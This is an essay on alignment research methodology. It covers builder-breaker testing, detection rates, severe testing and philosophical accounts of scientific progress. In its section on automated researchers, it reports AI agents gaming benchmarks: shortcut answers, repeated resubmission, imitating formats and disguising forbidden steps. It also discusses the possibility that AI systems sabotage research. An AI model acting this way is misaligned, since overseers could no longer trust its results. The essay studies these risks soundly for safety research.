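Turner's question suggests a way to make wrongly discarded designs easier to recover. When researchers eliminate a design, they could record the condition under which it fails. For the diamond design, they would write "fails if the network learns to represent its own training in detail" instead of "fails".

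This changes what follows from the elimination. Let *C* be the condition, and let *A* and *B* be the claims that two particular designs work:

- *A* or *B*.
- If *C*, then not *A*.
- So: *B*, or not *C*.

This conclusion is weaker than "*B*", but it remains true even if *C* turns out to be false. The researchers would then return design *A* to the list without having to work out again why they removed it.

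Conditions can also help researchers choose experiments. If twelve discarded designs all depend on the same condition, one good test of it affects all twelve, which makes it much more useful than testing a condition that only one design depends on. An ordinary list of failed designs doesn't show which of them share a condition.

However, refuting one condition may not save a design. If a design would fail under any of three independent conditions, each with an even chance of holding, there is only a one in eight chance that none of them holds. A condition may also be false of today's models and true of later ones, so the record should include the models on which researchers tested it. Otherwise somebody could bring back a design because a small network lacked an ability that a larger one has.

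A builder can also use the method to avoid discarding any design, by saying that each one fails only under conditions that nobody can test. Conditional records are most useful when *C* is specific enough to test and there is reason to expect the result to carry over to later systems. Some arguments for eliminating a design, such as Christiano's staged-video argument, hold whatever the network has learned, so they don't need a condition about it.

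### What an imperfect breaker leaves behind

Reopening discarded designs doesn't help with flawed designs that the breaker has missed. The number of missed designs depends on the detection rate, which is the breaker's chance of catching a flawed design.

Suppose that 10 of 10,000 designs work and the other 9,990 are flawed. A breaker who never rejects a working design and catches 70 per cent of the flawed ones leaves 2,997 flawed designs and 10 working ones. Only 0.3 per cent of the survivors work. The table shows how this changes with the breaker's skill:

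| Flawed designs caught | Working designs rejected | Working designs left | Flawed designs left | Share of survivors that work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 | 10 | 2,997 | 0.3% |
| 99% | 0 | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 99.9% | 0 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 99% | 8 | 2 | 100 | 2% |

Let *d* be the detection rate and *f* the probability that the breaker rejects a working design. The ratio of working to flawed designs among the survivors is then:

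(10 / 9,990) × (1 − *f*) / (1 − *d*)

Raising *d* from 99 to 99.9 per cent makes this ratio ten times larger. At 99 per cent the breaker already catches almost all flawed designs, but the few it misses matter because working designs are so rare.

The bottom row describes a breaker who accepts even very weak failure stories and rejects eight of the ten working designs. The share of survivors that work is still about six times as high as in the top row. A harsh standard can therefore be worth using despite its wrong discards if it rejects many more flawed designs and there are several working ones. If only one design works, a breaker this harsh has an 80 per cent chance of discarding it, in which case every survivor is flawed.

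Repeated attacks can make up for a mediocre breaker if the attacks are independent. Six independent rounds that each catch 70 per cent of the remaining flawed designs would leave about seven, and more than half of the surviving designs would work. But if 5 per cent of the flawed designs have a kind of flaw that this breaker can't recognise, about 500 flawed designs will survive any number of rounds, and the share of survivors that work will never rise above 2 per cent. A breaker who recognises different kinds of flaw would then help more than a hundred further rounds with the same one.

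The figure of 10 in 10,000 is invented. Nobody knows the true figure, which may be zero. The calculation shows why "we tried hard to break it and failed" can be either strong or weak evidence for a design. It is strong only if a flawed design would have been unlikely to survive the same treatment.

### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo bases her account of evidence in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018) on this idea. She argues that data support a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, one that would probably have exposed a flaw if the claim had one. Popper had also asked for serious attempts at refutation before calling a theory corroborated. Mayo connects a test's seriousness to the probability that it would have given a worse result if the claim were false, which people can sometimes measure. In the example of the 10,000 designs, this probability is the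 detection rate.

A test that is severe for one claim can be useless for another. A thousand ordinary conversations would probably reveal that a system is often rude, but almost nothing about whether it would hijack cameras, because the conversations never gave it the chance. Developers who report that a system "passed safety testing" therefore have to say which flaws the tests would have found.

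Severity differs from the probability that a claim is true. A test that catches 99 per cent of flawed designs sounds severe, yet 91 per cent of the survivors in the table are flawed. Mayo objects to judging a hypothesis by the share of true hypotheses in some pool. She thinks that share is a good guide for screening luggage, but not for deciding how well a particular hypothesis has been tested. Her objection is strong when people have detailed reasons for a design that set it apart from the rest of the pool. It is much weaker when a computer produces thousands of designs and only their test results distinguish them, because choosing among them is then a form of screening.

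Christiano's plans for a surviving design come close to severe testing. When a commenter asked what he would do before trusting such a design, he said he would try to make the system fail with hostile inputs, evaluate it under the worst changes to the training procedure that the safety argument still allows, and test the argument's main claims one at a time. If the argument is wrong, each of these checks is more likely to reveal the error than ordinary use would be.

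He would also want proofs where possible, but he didn't think a proof would rule out every attack. He guessed that someone like him, with a theoretical background but no special expertise in security, could take almost any practical system and quickly describe attacks that its security proof doesn't cover. A proof is a very severe test of whether a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but it doesn't test whether a real system satisfies those assumptions.

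### AI systems that propose and test designs

Researchers once proposed designs too slowly for the numbers in the survivor table to seem realistic, but AI agents can now produce designs in bulk. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an experiment in which nine agents worked on training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. Each method was scored by how much it closed the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap after spending seven days tuning existing methods. The agents closed 97 per cent in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

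The agents' success depended on the task they were given. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best ideas on a production-scale model, it gained half a point, which was within the noise. The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. For example, they noticed that the most common answer to a set of mathematics questions was often the right one. Wen and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and running ideas to designing evaluations.

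The August 2026 experiment on ten alignment failures was larger. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner built teams of five agents from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each team tried to reduce one failure, such as sycophancy, in a small open model. Each agent read earlier research and its teammates' results, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score. It repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours.

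The agents tried to maximise a method's score, which was the geometric mean of the fractions of the safety gap it closed on three to five benchmarks. A method that closed 60 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 40 per cent but a geometric mean of zero. An agent therefore couldn't win by closing the gap on one benchmark and neglecting another. Chen and colleagues also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

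They made the tests more severe in several ways. Each agent had to write a short paper describing its method before seeing any results, so it could not invent a rationale afterwards. They also kept one benchmark hidden from the agents, and the top-scoring method for each failure beat the untrained model there in all ten cases. They then used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, and tested those they chose with Petri, a tool that simulates situations designed to provoke misbehaviour. Petri was a fairer test because nobody had used it to select the methods. The methods beat the untrained model in almost every comparison.

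Selecting the method with the highest of many noisy scores usually overstates how good it is. Suppose 150 methods, roughly the number behind each reported winner, are all equally good, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest score will be about 5 points above the true value on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias. A fresh test removes it, as long as people don't also use that test to select methods.

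They also compared the agents with 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each to develop an idea. On all seven failures that the researchers addressed, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. But the agents had two days to revise their methods after seeing results, while the researchers couldn't revise their ideas this way. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the test of general abilities and scored above zero. Some of those ideas may have needed only a small repair, so the comparison could have wrongly ruled them out. The half-hour limit on training could also wrongly rule out methods that work slowly.

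The agents' search was also narrow. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. When Chen and colleagues restricted two more agents to ideas that another model rated as novel, the winning method for power-seeking did much better under Petri, but the winning method for sycophancy did worse. An agent that always starts with the dominant approach can miss a good design without rejecting it.

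*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes the same study more cautiously, calling the benchmarks "pre-specified" where the other version calls them objective. The cautious wording is better because people choose the benchmarks and language models grade many of the answers.

A check of all 1,601 of the agents' methods found cheating in 39. In 26 of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. In others, an agent imitated the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden step. None of these became a reported result. However, Claude Opus 4.8 both powered the agents and confirmed suspected cheating, so the count of 39 may leave out tricks that the model does not recognise as cheating.

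In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best attempt scored 65 per cent on a Petri audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. This time Claude Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent test.

### More proposals than people can judge

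Benchmarks could serve as the breaker in these experiments because the failures were already well known. Chen and colleagues contrast such failures with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as eliciting latent knowledge. The Alignment Research Center described the builder-breaker game for that problem.

In an April 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained why this difference matters. He distinguished three kinds of research by how people evaluate the results. In the first, they check whether a number has gone up. In the second, ordinary empirical science, they also have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what it means, but further experiments can correct them. In the third, conceptual research, they can only think and argue. People have a weaker record with this kind, and disagreements in fields such as philosophy can last for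 centuries. Carlsmith counts the early papers on iterated amplification and debate as conceptual research, and most of Christiano's failure stories would be too.

He also distinguished judging a piece of research from judging the process that produced it. A reader who can't check every step of a colleague's argument may still know that the colleague is competent and honest. People often lack that knowledge about an AI system, so they have to rely more on checking the work itself. If the system is deliberately sabotaging the research, the check has to be much stronger.

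Carlsmith is nevertheless fairly optimistic. He thinks AI systems could first automate the empirical work, which people can judge reasonably well, and use it to improve the methods for judging conceptual work. This would in effect improve the breaker before anyone relied on the builder's most difficult proposals. For example, the systems could run many experiments on debate between AI systems, or on how honesty in easy cases carries over to hard ones.

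Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if no AI system intends any harm. If developers train agents to produce research that people approve of, the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones people don't notice.

The earlier example of a blind spot shows how large this effect could be. In that example, 5 per cent of the flawed designs had flaws that the breaker couldn't recognise, and at best 2 per cent of the survivors worked. Suppose the builder is now an AI system that has learned what this breaker accepts, and half of its flawed designs have flaws that the breaker can't recognise. Nearly 5,000 flawed designs survive, and only 0.2 per cent of the survivors work. The detection rate has fallen because the builder has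 changed, even though the breaker is as good as before.

If the 10,000 designs become a million and everything else stays in proportion, a hundred times as many will survive and the same share of the survivors will work. But people with a hundred times as much to read may read less carefully. Bowkis and colleagues add that a large body of research can look more convincing than it is. Ten papers may each provide evidence that a system is safe, but if they all rely on the same mistaken assumption about how AI systems behave, they could all be wrong.

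Reviewers with limited time can do better by combining quick and careful reviews. Suppose they have 1,000 hours and one design in 1,000 works. A careful review takes ten hours and catches 99 per cent of flawed designs, a quick one takes an hour and catches 70 per cent, and neither rejects a working design.

| Use of the 1,000 hours | Designs examined | Working designs found, on average | Flawed survivors, on average |
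|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviews only | 100 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Quick reviews only | 1,000 | 1 | 300 |
| Quick review, then careful review of survivors | 250 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Using both quick and careful review finds more working designs than careful review alone and leaves fewer flawed ones. Automated benchmarks could provide the quick review. But the bottom row assumes that the two reviews miss different flaws. If careful reviewers also tend to miss the flaws that escape the quick review, most of the benefit disappears.

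Researchers can estimate a detection rate by planting flaws and counting how many the reviewers find. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one team has an AI agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to catch them with AI assistance. Establishing a high rate takes many planted errors. Catching all of 300 gives reasonable confidence that the rate is at least 99 per cent, because reviewers with a lower rate would have less than about a 5 per cent chance of doing so. Catching all of 30 supports a rate of only about 90 per cent. However many errors are planted, the estimate applies only to the kinds that somebody knew how to plant.

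## Whether ruling out candidates counts as progress

Even a breaker who never made a mistake would produce only a list of designs that fail. Whether such a list is progress depends on what counts as an improvement. Philosophers of science have argued about this for decades, because scientists also discard most of their theories.

*Scientific Progress*, by the philosopher Finnur Dellsén, compares four accounts of what makes science progress. Its theories might get closer to the truth, or it might solve more problems, accumulate knowledge, or increase understanding. His example is the atom. John Dalton thought atoms were indivisible, J. J. Thomson concluded that they contain electrons, Ernest Rutherford added a nucleus, and Niels Bohr allowed the electrons to gain or lose energy only in fixed amounts. Each theory improved on the one before, but all four were false, so progress can't just mean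 finding a true theory.

### Closeness to the truth

Popper thought that scientists make progress when they replace one false theory with another that is closer to the truth. He tried to define "closer" by comparing what the theories imply. In his definition, theory *A* is closer to the truth than theory *B* if *A* implies every truth that *B* implies, *B* implies every falsehood that *A* implies, and the two theories are not equivalent.

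In 1974 David Miller and Pavel Tichý showed that this definition fails. *What is Wrong with Verisimilitude* (Smith, 1984), which also credits John Harris, states that on Popper's definition a theory can be closer to the truth than another only if it contains no false sentences. The definition therefore can't rank false theories, which is what Popper wanted it for.

For example, suppose *A* is the theory that there are nine planets and *B* is the theory that there are twenty, when there are actually eight. *A* has a true consequence that *B* lacks, "There are fewer than fifteen planets." It also has a false consequence, "The number of planets is odd." Joining the two gives "There are fewer than fifteen planets, and their number is odd," which is a false consequence of *A* but not a consequence of *B*. So on Popper's definition, *A* is no closer to the truth than *B*.

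The same trick works for any two false theories, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Why Popper’s definition of truthlikeness fails* explains. Let *f* be any false consequence of *A*. There are two ways in which *A* might improve on *B*:

- *A* has a true consequence *a* that *B* lacks. Then "*a* and *f*" is a false consequence of *A* that *B* also lacks.
- *B* has a false consequence *g* that *A* lacks. Then *B* implies "if *f*, then *g*", which logicians count as true because *f* is false. *A* can't imply it, or *A* would imply *g* as well. So *B* has a true consequence that *A* lacks.

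Either way, the improvement brings a loss that the definition forbids.

The philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto and others replaced Popper's definition with one based on similarity. They list the possible answers to a question and measure how far each is from the right answer. A theory scores well if it allows an answer close to the right one and excludes wrong answers, especially distant ones. Since there are eight planets, a theory that says there are nine scores better than one that says there are twenty. Miller objected that describing the same possibilities in a different language can reverse the ranking of two theories.

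Niiniluoto's *Scientific Progress* (2002), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of someone who believes that there are nine or twenty planets, then learns that there are eight or twenty. The new information is true, but combining it with the old belief leaves only twenty. This person has correctly ruled out nine but is now further from the truth.

### Problems, knowledge and understanding

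Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, argued that nobody can compare the truth of theories from before and after a scientific revolution, because the basic concepts change. He measured progress by the puzzles scientists can solve. Larry Laudan developed this into a formula: a theory gains credit for the number and importance of the empirical problems it solves, and loses it for the anomalies and conceptual problems it creates. Scientists judge all of this by the standards of their own research tradition.

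The formula's result depends on how people count problems. Newton's mechanics solves one problem if the orbit of Mars counts as a single problem, but infinitely many if the planet's position at each moment counts separately. Alexander Bird raised a more serious objection. The fourteenth-century scholar Nicole Oresme believed that hot goat's blood could split diamonds. If he had adopted a false theory to explain how, he would have solved a problem by his own standards, yet science would have gained nothing.

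Bird holds that science progresses when it accumulates knowledge, which requires true and well-justified beliefs. The physicist René Blondlot believed in "N-rays" because of observations he had reason to distrust. Bird argues that even if N-rays had existed, Blondlot's belief would not have been progress.

On Dellsén's own account, science progresses when people can correctly explain or predict more of the world, which is different from knowing more. The rate of out-of-hospital births in Berlin rises with the city's stork population, and a person can know this without understanding anything about births. Conversely, Albert Einstein explained in 1905 why tiny particles jiggle in a fluid, using a theory of heat that was still speculative. Dellsén counts this as progress, although the theory lacked the justification that knowledge requires.

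Dellsén later argued, in *Understanding scientific progress* (2021), that science progresses when researchers publish results that make it possible for anyone to understand more. On this view, a counterexample that a company keeps to itself is not yet progress for the field. Similarly, Christiano writes in *My research methodology* that much of his own progress consisted of rediscovering for himself things other people already knew. This may have been progress for him, but other researchers gained from it only where he explained an idea better than they could.

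### Three kinds of negative result

These accounts are easier to compare on particular cases:

- **Incidental flaw.** Raters tick a box for each thing they dislike in an answer, and the system earns more reward for fewer ticks. It learns to return blank answers, which contain nothing to dislike. The designer can repair this by having the raters score usefulness too.
- **Failed family.** Christiano's staged-video argument shows that no design that ranks plans only by their predicted videos can distinguish a real success from a perfect fake.
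- **Impossibility proof.** Someone states a standard precisely and proves that no design can meet it.

Nobody has proved that no design can meet Christiano's worst-case standard, which is still too informal for such a proof. Computer scientists have proved similar results about other systems, such as the CAP theorem for databases. Suppose a bank keeps copies of its accounts in London and Tokyo. It wants every query to get an answer, every answer to give the latest balance, and both to remain true when the link between the cities fails. While the link is down, a customer withdraws money in London and then asks for the balance in Tokyo. The Tokyo computer must either give no answer or give the old balance, so no design can meet all three requirements.

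The table gives a verdict for each account, and also for whether the result brings researchers nearer to a working design.

| | Incidental flaw | Failed family | Impossibility proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer to the truth | Usually a little | Yes | Yes |
| More problems solved | Not until someone repairs it | Partly | Yes, if researchers give up the standard |
| More knowledge | Yes, but trivial | Yes | Yes |
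| More understanding | Hardly any | Yes | Only if people can see why it holds |
| Working design nearer | Hardly | Usually | Not for that standard |

If the flaw is incidental, researchers who find the blank answers learn a fact about one version of one design. Bird counts even cataloguing stars as progress, so he would presumably count this. The researchers also understand why the answers are blank, but that explanation helps only with designs that use the same scoring rule. On Laudan's account, they have found a problem and will make progress when they solve it.

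Discovering the flaw in the tick boxes can also take researchers further from the truth. Suppose they believe that the solution is either this design or a much worse one. If they discard this design because of the tick boxes, they are left with the worse one, even though a repaired version of this design would have been close to what they were looking for. Similarly, someone who believes there are either nine or twenty planets, and correctly rules out nine, will conclude that there are twenty, which is further from the true number, eight.

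When the staged-video argument rules out a family of designs, researchers learn something true about infinitely many designs. They can also explain how a system can earn high ratings and still cause a disaster. That solves an explanatory problem but not the problem of finding a design, so on Laudan's account this is only partial progress. The gain in understanding is clearer, because researchers can predict which unwritten designs will have this weakness and can see what to change.

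Bird's requirement of justification also matters for other families. Christiano's first failure story for imitative generalisation was impossible, although he later found a better one. If the obvious versions of the design do fail, then by the standard of closeness to the truth, Christiano improved his beliefs when he first concluded that they fail. On Bird's account, he could not know this until he had a sound reason.

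An impossibility proof provides both truth and strong justification, but whether it also provides understanding depends on the proof. The bank can't have all three guarantees because news of the withdrawal hasn't reached Tokyo, and anyone can understand that reason. But a computer might prove a result by checking millions of cases, leaving people certain that no design exists without knowing why.

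Laudan would also count the proof as progress if researchers responded by dropping the problem, because he thinks a tradition can improve by recognising that an unsolved problem is a pseudo-problem. But he thinks it can also improve by accepting solutions once considered inadequate. Researchers who decided that staged videos no longer mattered could therefore count as making progress, even though their systems would be as dangerous as before. This is a strong reason not to judge alignment research by Laudan's account alone.

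### Knowing more and getting nearer

The accounts disagree mainly because most of them measure what people know about designs, while developers also want to know how far they are from a working one. Laudan's account comes closest to measuring that distance, since finding a working design is itself a problem to solve.

Niiniluoto's score shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose the question is which of ten designs work. Each design either works or doesn't, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible answers. Let the distance between two answers be the share of designs on which they disagree. With one choice of weights in the proportion that Niiniluoto recommends, the score is:

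1 − ⅔ × (distance from the truth to the nearest answer still open) − ⅓ × (total distance to all open answers / total distance to all 1,024 answers)

Someone who knows nothing scores 0.67. Correctly ruling out one design raises the score to 0.85, and a second raises it to 0.93. The score reaches 1 after ten correct verdicts. These figures are the same whether several designs work or none do, so researchers could score 1 by learning that no design on the list works.

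The score is also a crude measure of knowledge. With these weights, wrongly ruling out a design that works raises the score from 0.67 to 0.75, even though that design could be the only one that matters to a developer. The score rises because the researchers' belief is now more specific and is wrong about only one design in ten.

Niiniluoto distinguishes measuring progress from the starting point and measuring it from the destination. A traveller who wants to get as far as possible from Helsinki can measure the distance from the city, but one who wants to reach San Francisco has to measure the distance left. The two measures always agree only if there is one route. Kuhn preferred to measure science from its starting point. Counting broken designs also measures progress this way, but developers are trying to reach a particular destination, a design that works.

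Nobody knows which alignment design will work, so researchers can only estimate how much work remains. Finding an incidental flaw in a design saves them only the time they would have spent on that version. Ruling out a whole family of designs can save years of work and give a requirement for the next proposal, although it may also lower the odds that other designs with the same difficulty will succeed.

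If researchers prove that no design can meet a safety standard, they learn that they were never getting closer to one that does. Niiniluoto calls a goal utopian if people can neither reach nor approach it, and gives the example of walking to the moon. But people can approach some goals they can't reach, such as moral perfection. A safety standard could be one of these goals if designs can meet it in more and more situations but never in all of them.

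A proof can also bring people nearer to a design that meets a different standard. Once the bank's engineers know they can't have all three guarantees, they can decide which one to give up when the link fails. They might let customers see an old balance but refuse large withdrawals. Without the theorem, they could spend years repairing one guarantee and breaking another.

### Maps and productive mistakes

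In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Demski counts identifying unworkable kinds of proposals as progress, but he wants each counterexample to rule out as many similar proposals as possible. He also considers a breaker who suspects that a whole plan is doomed but can find only small technical flaws. If the suspicion is right, the breaker can still rule out the builder's proposals one by one, which Demski calls "a fine type of progress, even if slow".

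This seems to give too much credit for finding incidental flaws like the blank answers, since a builder can patch them faster than a breaker can find new ones. Demski has a better defence of small objections, which is that they force the builder to be precise. He says that researchers who play the game notice that terms such as "agent", "optimization" and "values" keep coming up, and that confusion about these terms is holding them back. Finding this out increases understanding even if nobody can say how much of the design space remains.

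Demski's picture of the search as a game of marking a map best fits families of designs that have failed. An impossibility proof would let researchers mark the whole map as unworkable by one standard, but they would still lack a robust plan to avoid catastrophe, which is the goal of the game. Turner's dispute with Demski also highlighted that players can forget a mark may be wrong.

Adam Shimi, a researcher at the alignment start-up Conjecture, cares more about what people can keep from a failed proposal. In *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, he says that he wouldn't bet on any current alignment proposal but thinks the field is making progress. He borrows the idea of a productive mistake from the mathematician Goro Shimura, who envied his friend Yutaka Taniyama for making mistakes "mostly in the right direction". Shimura and Taniyama formulated a conjecture that Andrew Wiles later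 used to prove Fermat's last theorem.

Shimi also points out that Copernicus's model of the solar system did not at first predict observations as well as Ptolemy's. In alignment, he disagrees with how the Alignment Research Center stated the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and with every solution it proposed. He still values the work because it made people try to solve the problem, or explain why it can't be solved or misses what matters.

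It is hard to tell which mistakes are productive. One commenter replied that many ideas that looked like garbage at first really were garbage, and asked what the good ones had in common at the time. Shimi's historical examples can't answer this, because he chose them knowing how they turned out. The commenter added that many odd ideas in history solved some important problem, whereas alignment researchers have to solve one particular problem.

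Niiniluoto has a similar difficulty with past theories. He estimates how close an old theory was to the truth by comparing it with the theory scientists accept now. Alignment researchers have no accepted solution to compare their mistakes with, so they can estimate the direction of a mistake only from their present evidence. They can at least ask whether the mistake helps anyone explain or predict more. The staged-video argument passes this test easily, while the blank answers barely pass. Shimi omits impossibility proofs from his essay, although he praises complexity theorists for studying why problems are hard.

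### Impossibility as a result

Another commenter noticed this gap, writing that Shimi's optimism assumed the problem has a solution, whereas some open problems in mathematics and computer science have turned out to have none. The commenter's examples included the CAP theorem and the Abel–Ruffini theorem, which shows that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Learning that a problem has no solution is valuable because people can stop looking for one and do something else.

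The commenter argued that a community that assumes alignment is solvable should have at least a few people trying to prove it isn't. Shimi later told the commenter that he was very open to impossibility arguments. Someone else pointed out that nobody has proved that the research programmes Shimi described are doomed. That is a fair reply to anyone who wants to abandon those programmes, but it doesn't count against looking for a proof.

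This interest extends beyond online forums. The UK's AI Security Institute has a research agenda on how training shapes a system's behaviour in new situations. The institute's *Learning Theory* lists impossibility results among the useful products of that research, along with new algorithms and ways to predict failures.

Christiano counts explaining why alignment might be impossible as a second kind of "victory condition". The explanation could come from combining his failure stories into one, or from finding a simple situation in which someone can say what causes misalignment but nobody can see how to avoid it. Neither would prove that alignment is impossible. He also calls the explanation a consolation prize, which seems the better name because developers would still have no design.

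He compares the problem to P versus NP, the unsolved question in computer science of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Researchers have learned a lot about why it is hard. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed that no argument can settle it by treating algorithms as black boxes, considering only their inputs and outputs. They ruled out a whole family of proofs and explained why those proofs fail, but left the question open. Christiano's best results against families of designs are similar.

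For Christiano, an incidental flaw in one design would contribute little to a unified explanation of why designs fail, because it has nothing in common with other failures. Most of the material for that explanation would come from families of designs that failed. An impossibility proof would be the most complete form of the explanation, which Christiano counts as a second kind of victory, but it would show only that the standard defined in the proof can't be met.

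He also says that he doesn't yet see any good reason why alignment should be impossible, and that this makes him a bit more optimistic. Failing to find such a reason, like failing to find rival theories, is only as informative as the search was thorough. For example, trisecting an arbitrary angle with compass and straightedge is impossible, but mathematicians took about two thousand years to prove it.

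### Whether a proposal reaches the hard part

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks most proposals don't address the main difficulty. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, he discusses about a dozen research plans. He expects what he calls a sharp left turn, when an AI system's abilities will extend far beyond the situations it was trained on but its good behaviour will not carry over in the same way.

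One plan is to train systems to be truthful, so that people can ask them whether they are plotting anything. Soares replies that nobody knows how to keep a very capable system aimed at any chosen goal through such a change, even a goal as simple as making diamonds, so in his view the plan assumes a solution to the hard problem. Other plans try to avoid the problem, such as by splitting AI into many narrow services so that no single system becomes dangerous.

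Soares makes an exception for John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions. Wentworth suspects that the world largely determines which concepts are useful, and that people could therefore learn to recognise the concepts inside even a very alien mind. Soares expects this to fail, but he thinks success would solve a large part of the problem. If two hundred people were pursuing a hundred such attempts, largely uncorrelated, he would start to think the odds were good.

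This distinction affects how much researchers learn from breaking a design. If a plan never addresses the sharp left turn, they can find an incidental flaw in the plan and learn nothing about that problem. If Wentworth's work failed because minds do not share concepts, they would learn something important. By the same reasoning, an impossibility proof would be valuable only if its standard covered what happens to a system after its abilities outgrow its training.

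But Soares's criticism is itself an argument against a family of plans, since he rejects several of them for the same reason. People who accept his reason have learned something from those failures, but they won't learn much more by refuting a twentieth plan of the same kind. He describes his own forecast as "death by problem not assailed" and says he considers the problem normally hard, not extraordinarily hard.

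His argument depends on a sharp left turn happening, which other researchers doubt. He doesn't expect much more evidence about it beforehand, so experiments on today's models can't easily prove him wrong. He also criticises mostly imaginary versions of his colleagues, and warns that he has probably misunderstood some of their plans.

In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (November 2025), a researcher writing as TsviBT suggests how to learn more from each failed proposal. TsviBT advises researchers to break about five complete proposals, do something else for a while, then propose one or two and break those too. They should continue until they find the fundamental reasons why a proposal can't work. TsviBT recommends starting with complete proposals because people who work only on components don't learn to spot "shell games", in which each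 part of a plan seems to work because its author has moved the hard problem into another part.

After a failure, researchers should make a bold generalisation, such as "no alignment proposal can work unless it does X", and then attack it. By this standard, the blank answers are only a starting point, and the goal is to rule out a whole family of designs. The extreme case would be an impossibility proof, which would show that any working design must do something that no design can do.

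TsviBT calls this the reverse of the builder-breaker game. A breaker can refute "this design is safe" with one story in which it fails, but a critic of "every working design does *X*" would ideally produce a working design that doesn't do *X*, and nobody has one. The critic has to argue that such a design is possible, which is much harder than describing a failure. A mistaken generalisation could therefore stand for years and keep researchers away from good designs. TsviBT warns that sweeping claims are more likely to be wrong. He presents the advice as the opinion of someone who worked on the problem for about ten years, and offers no evidence that it works.
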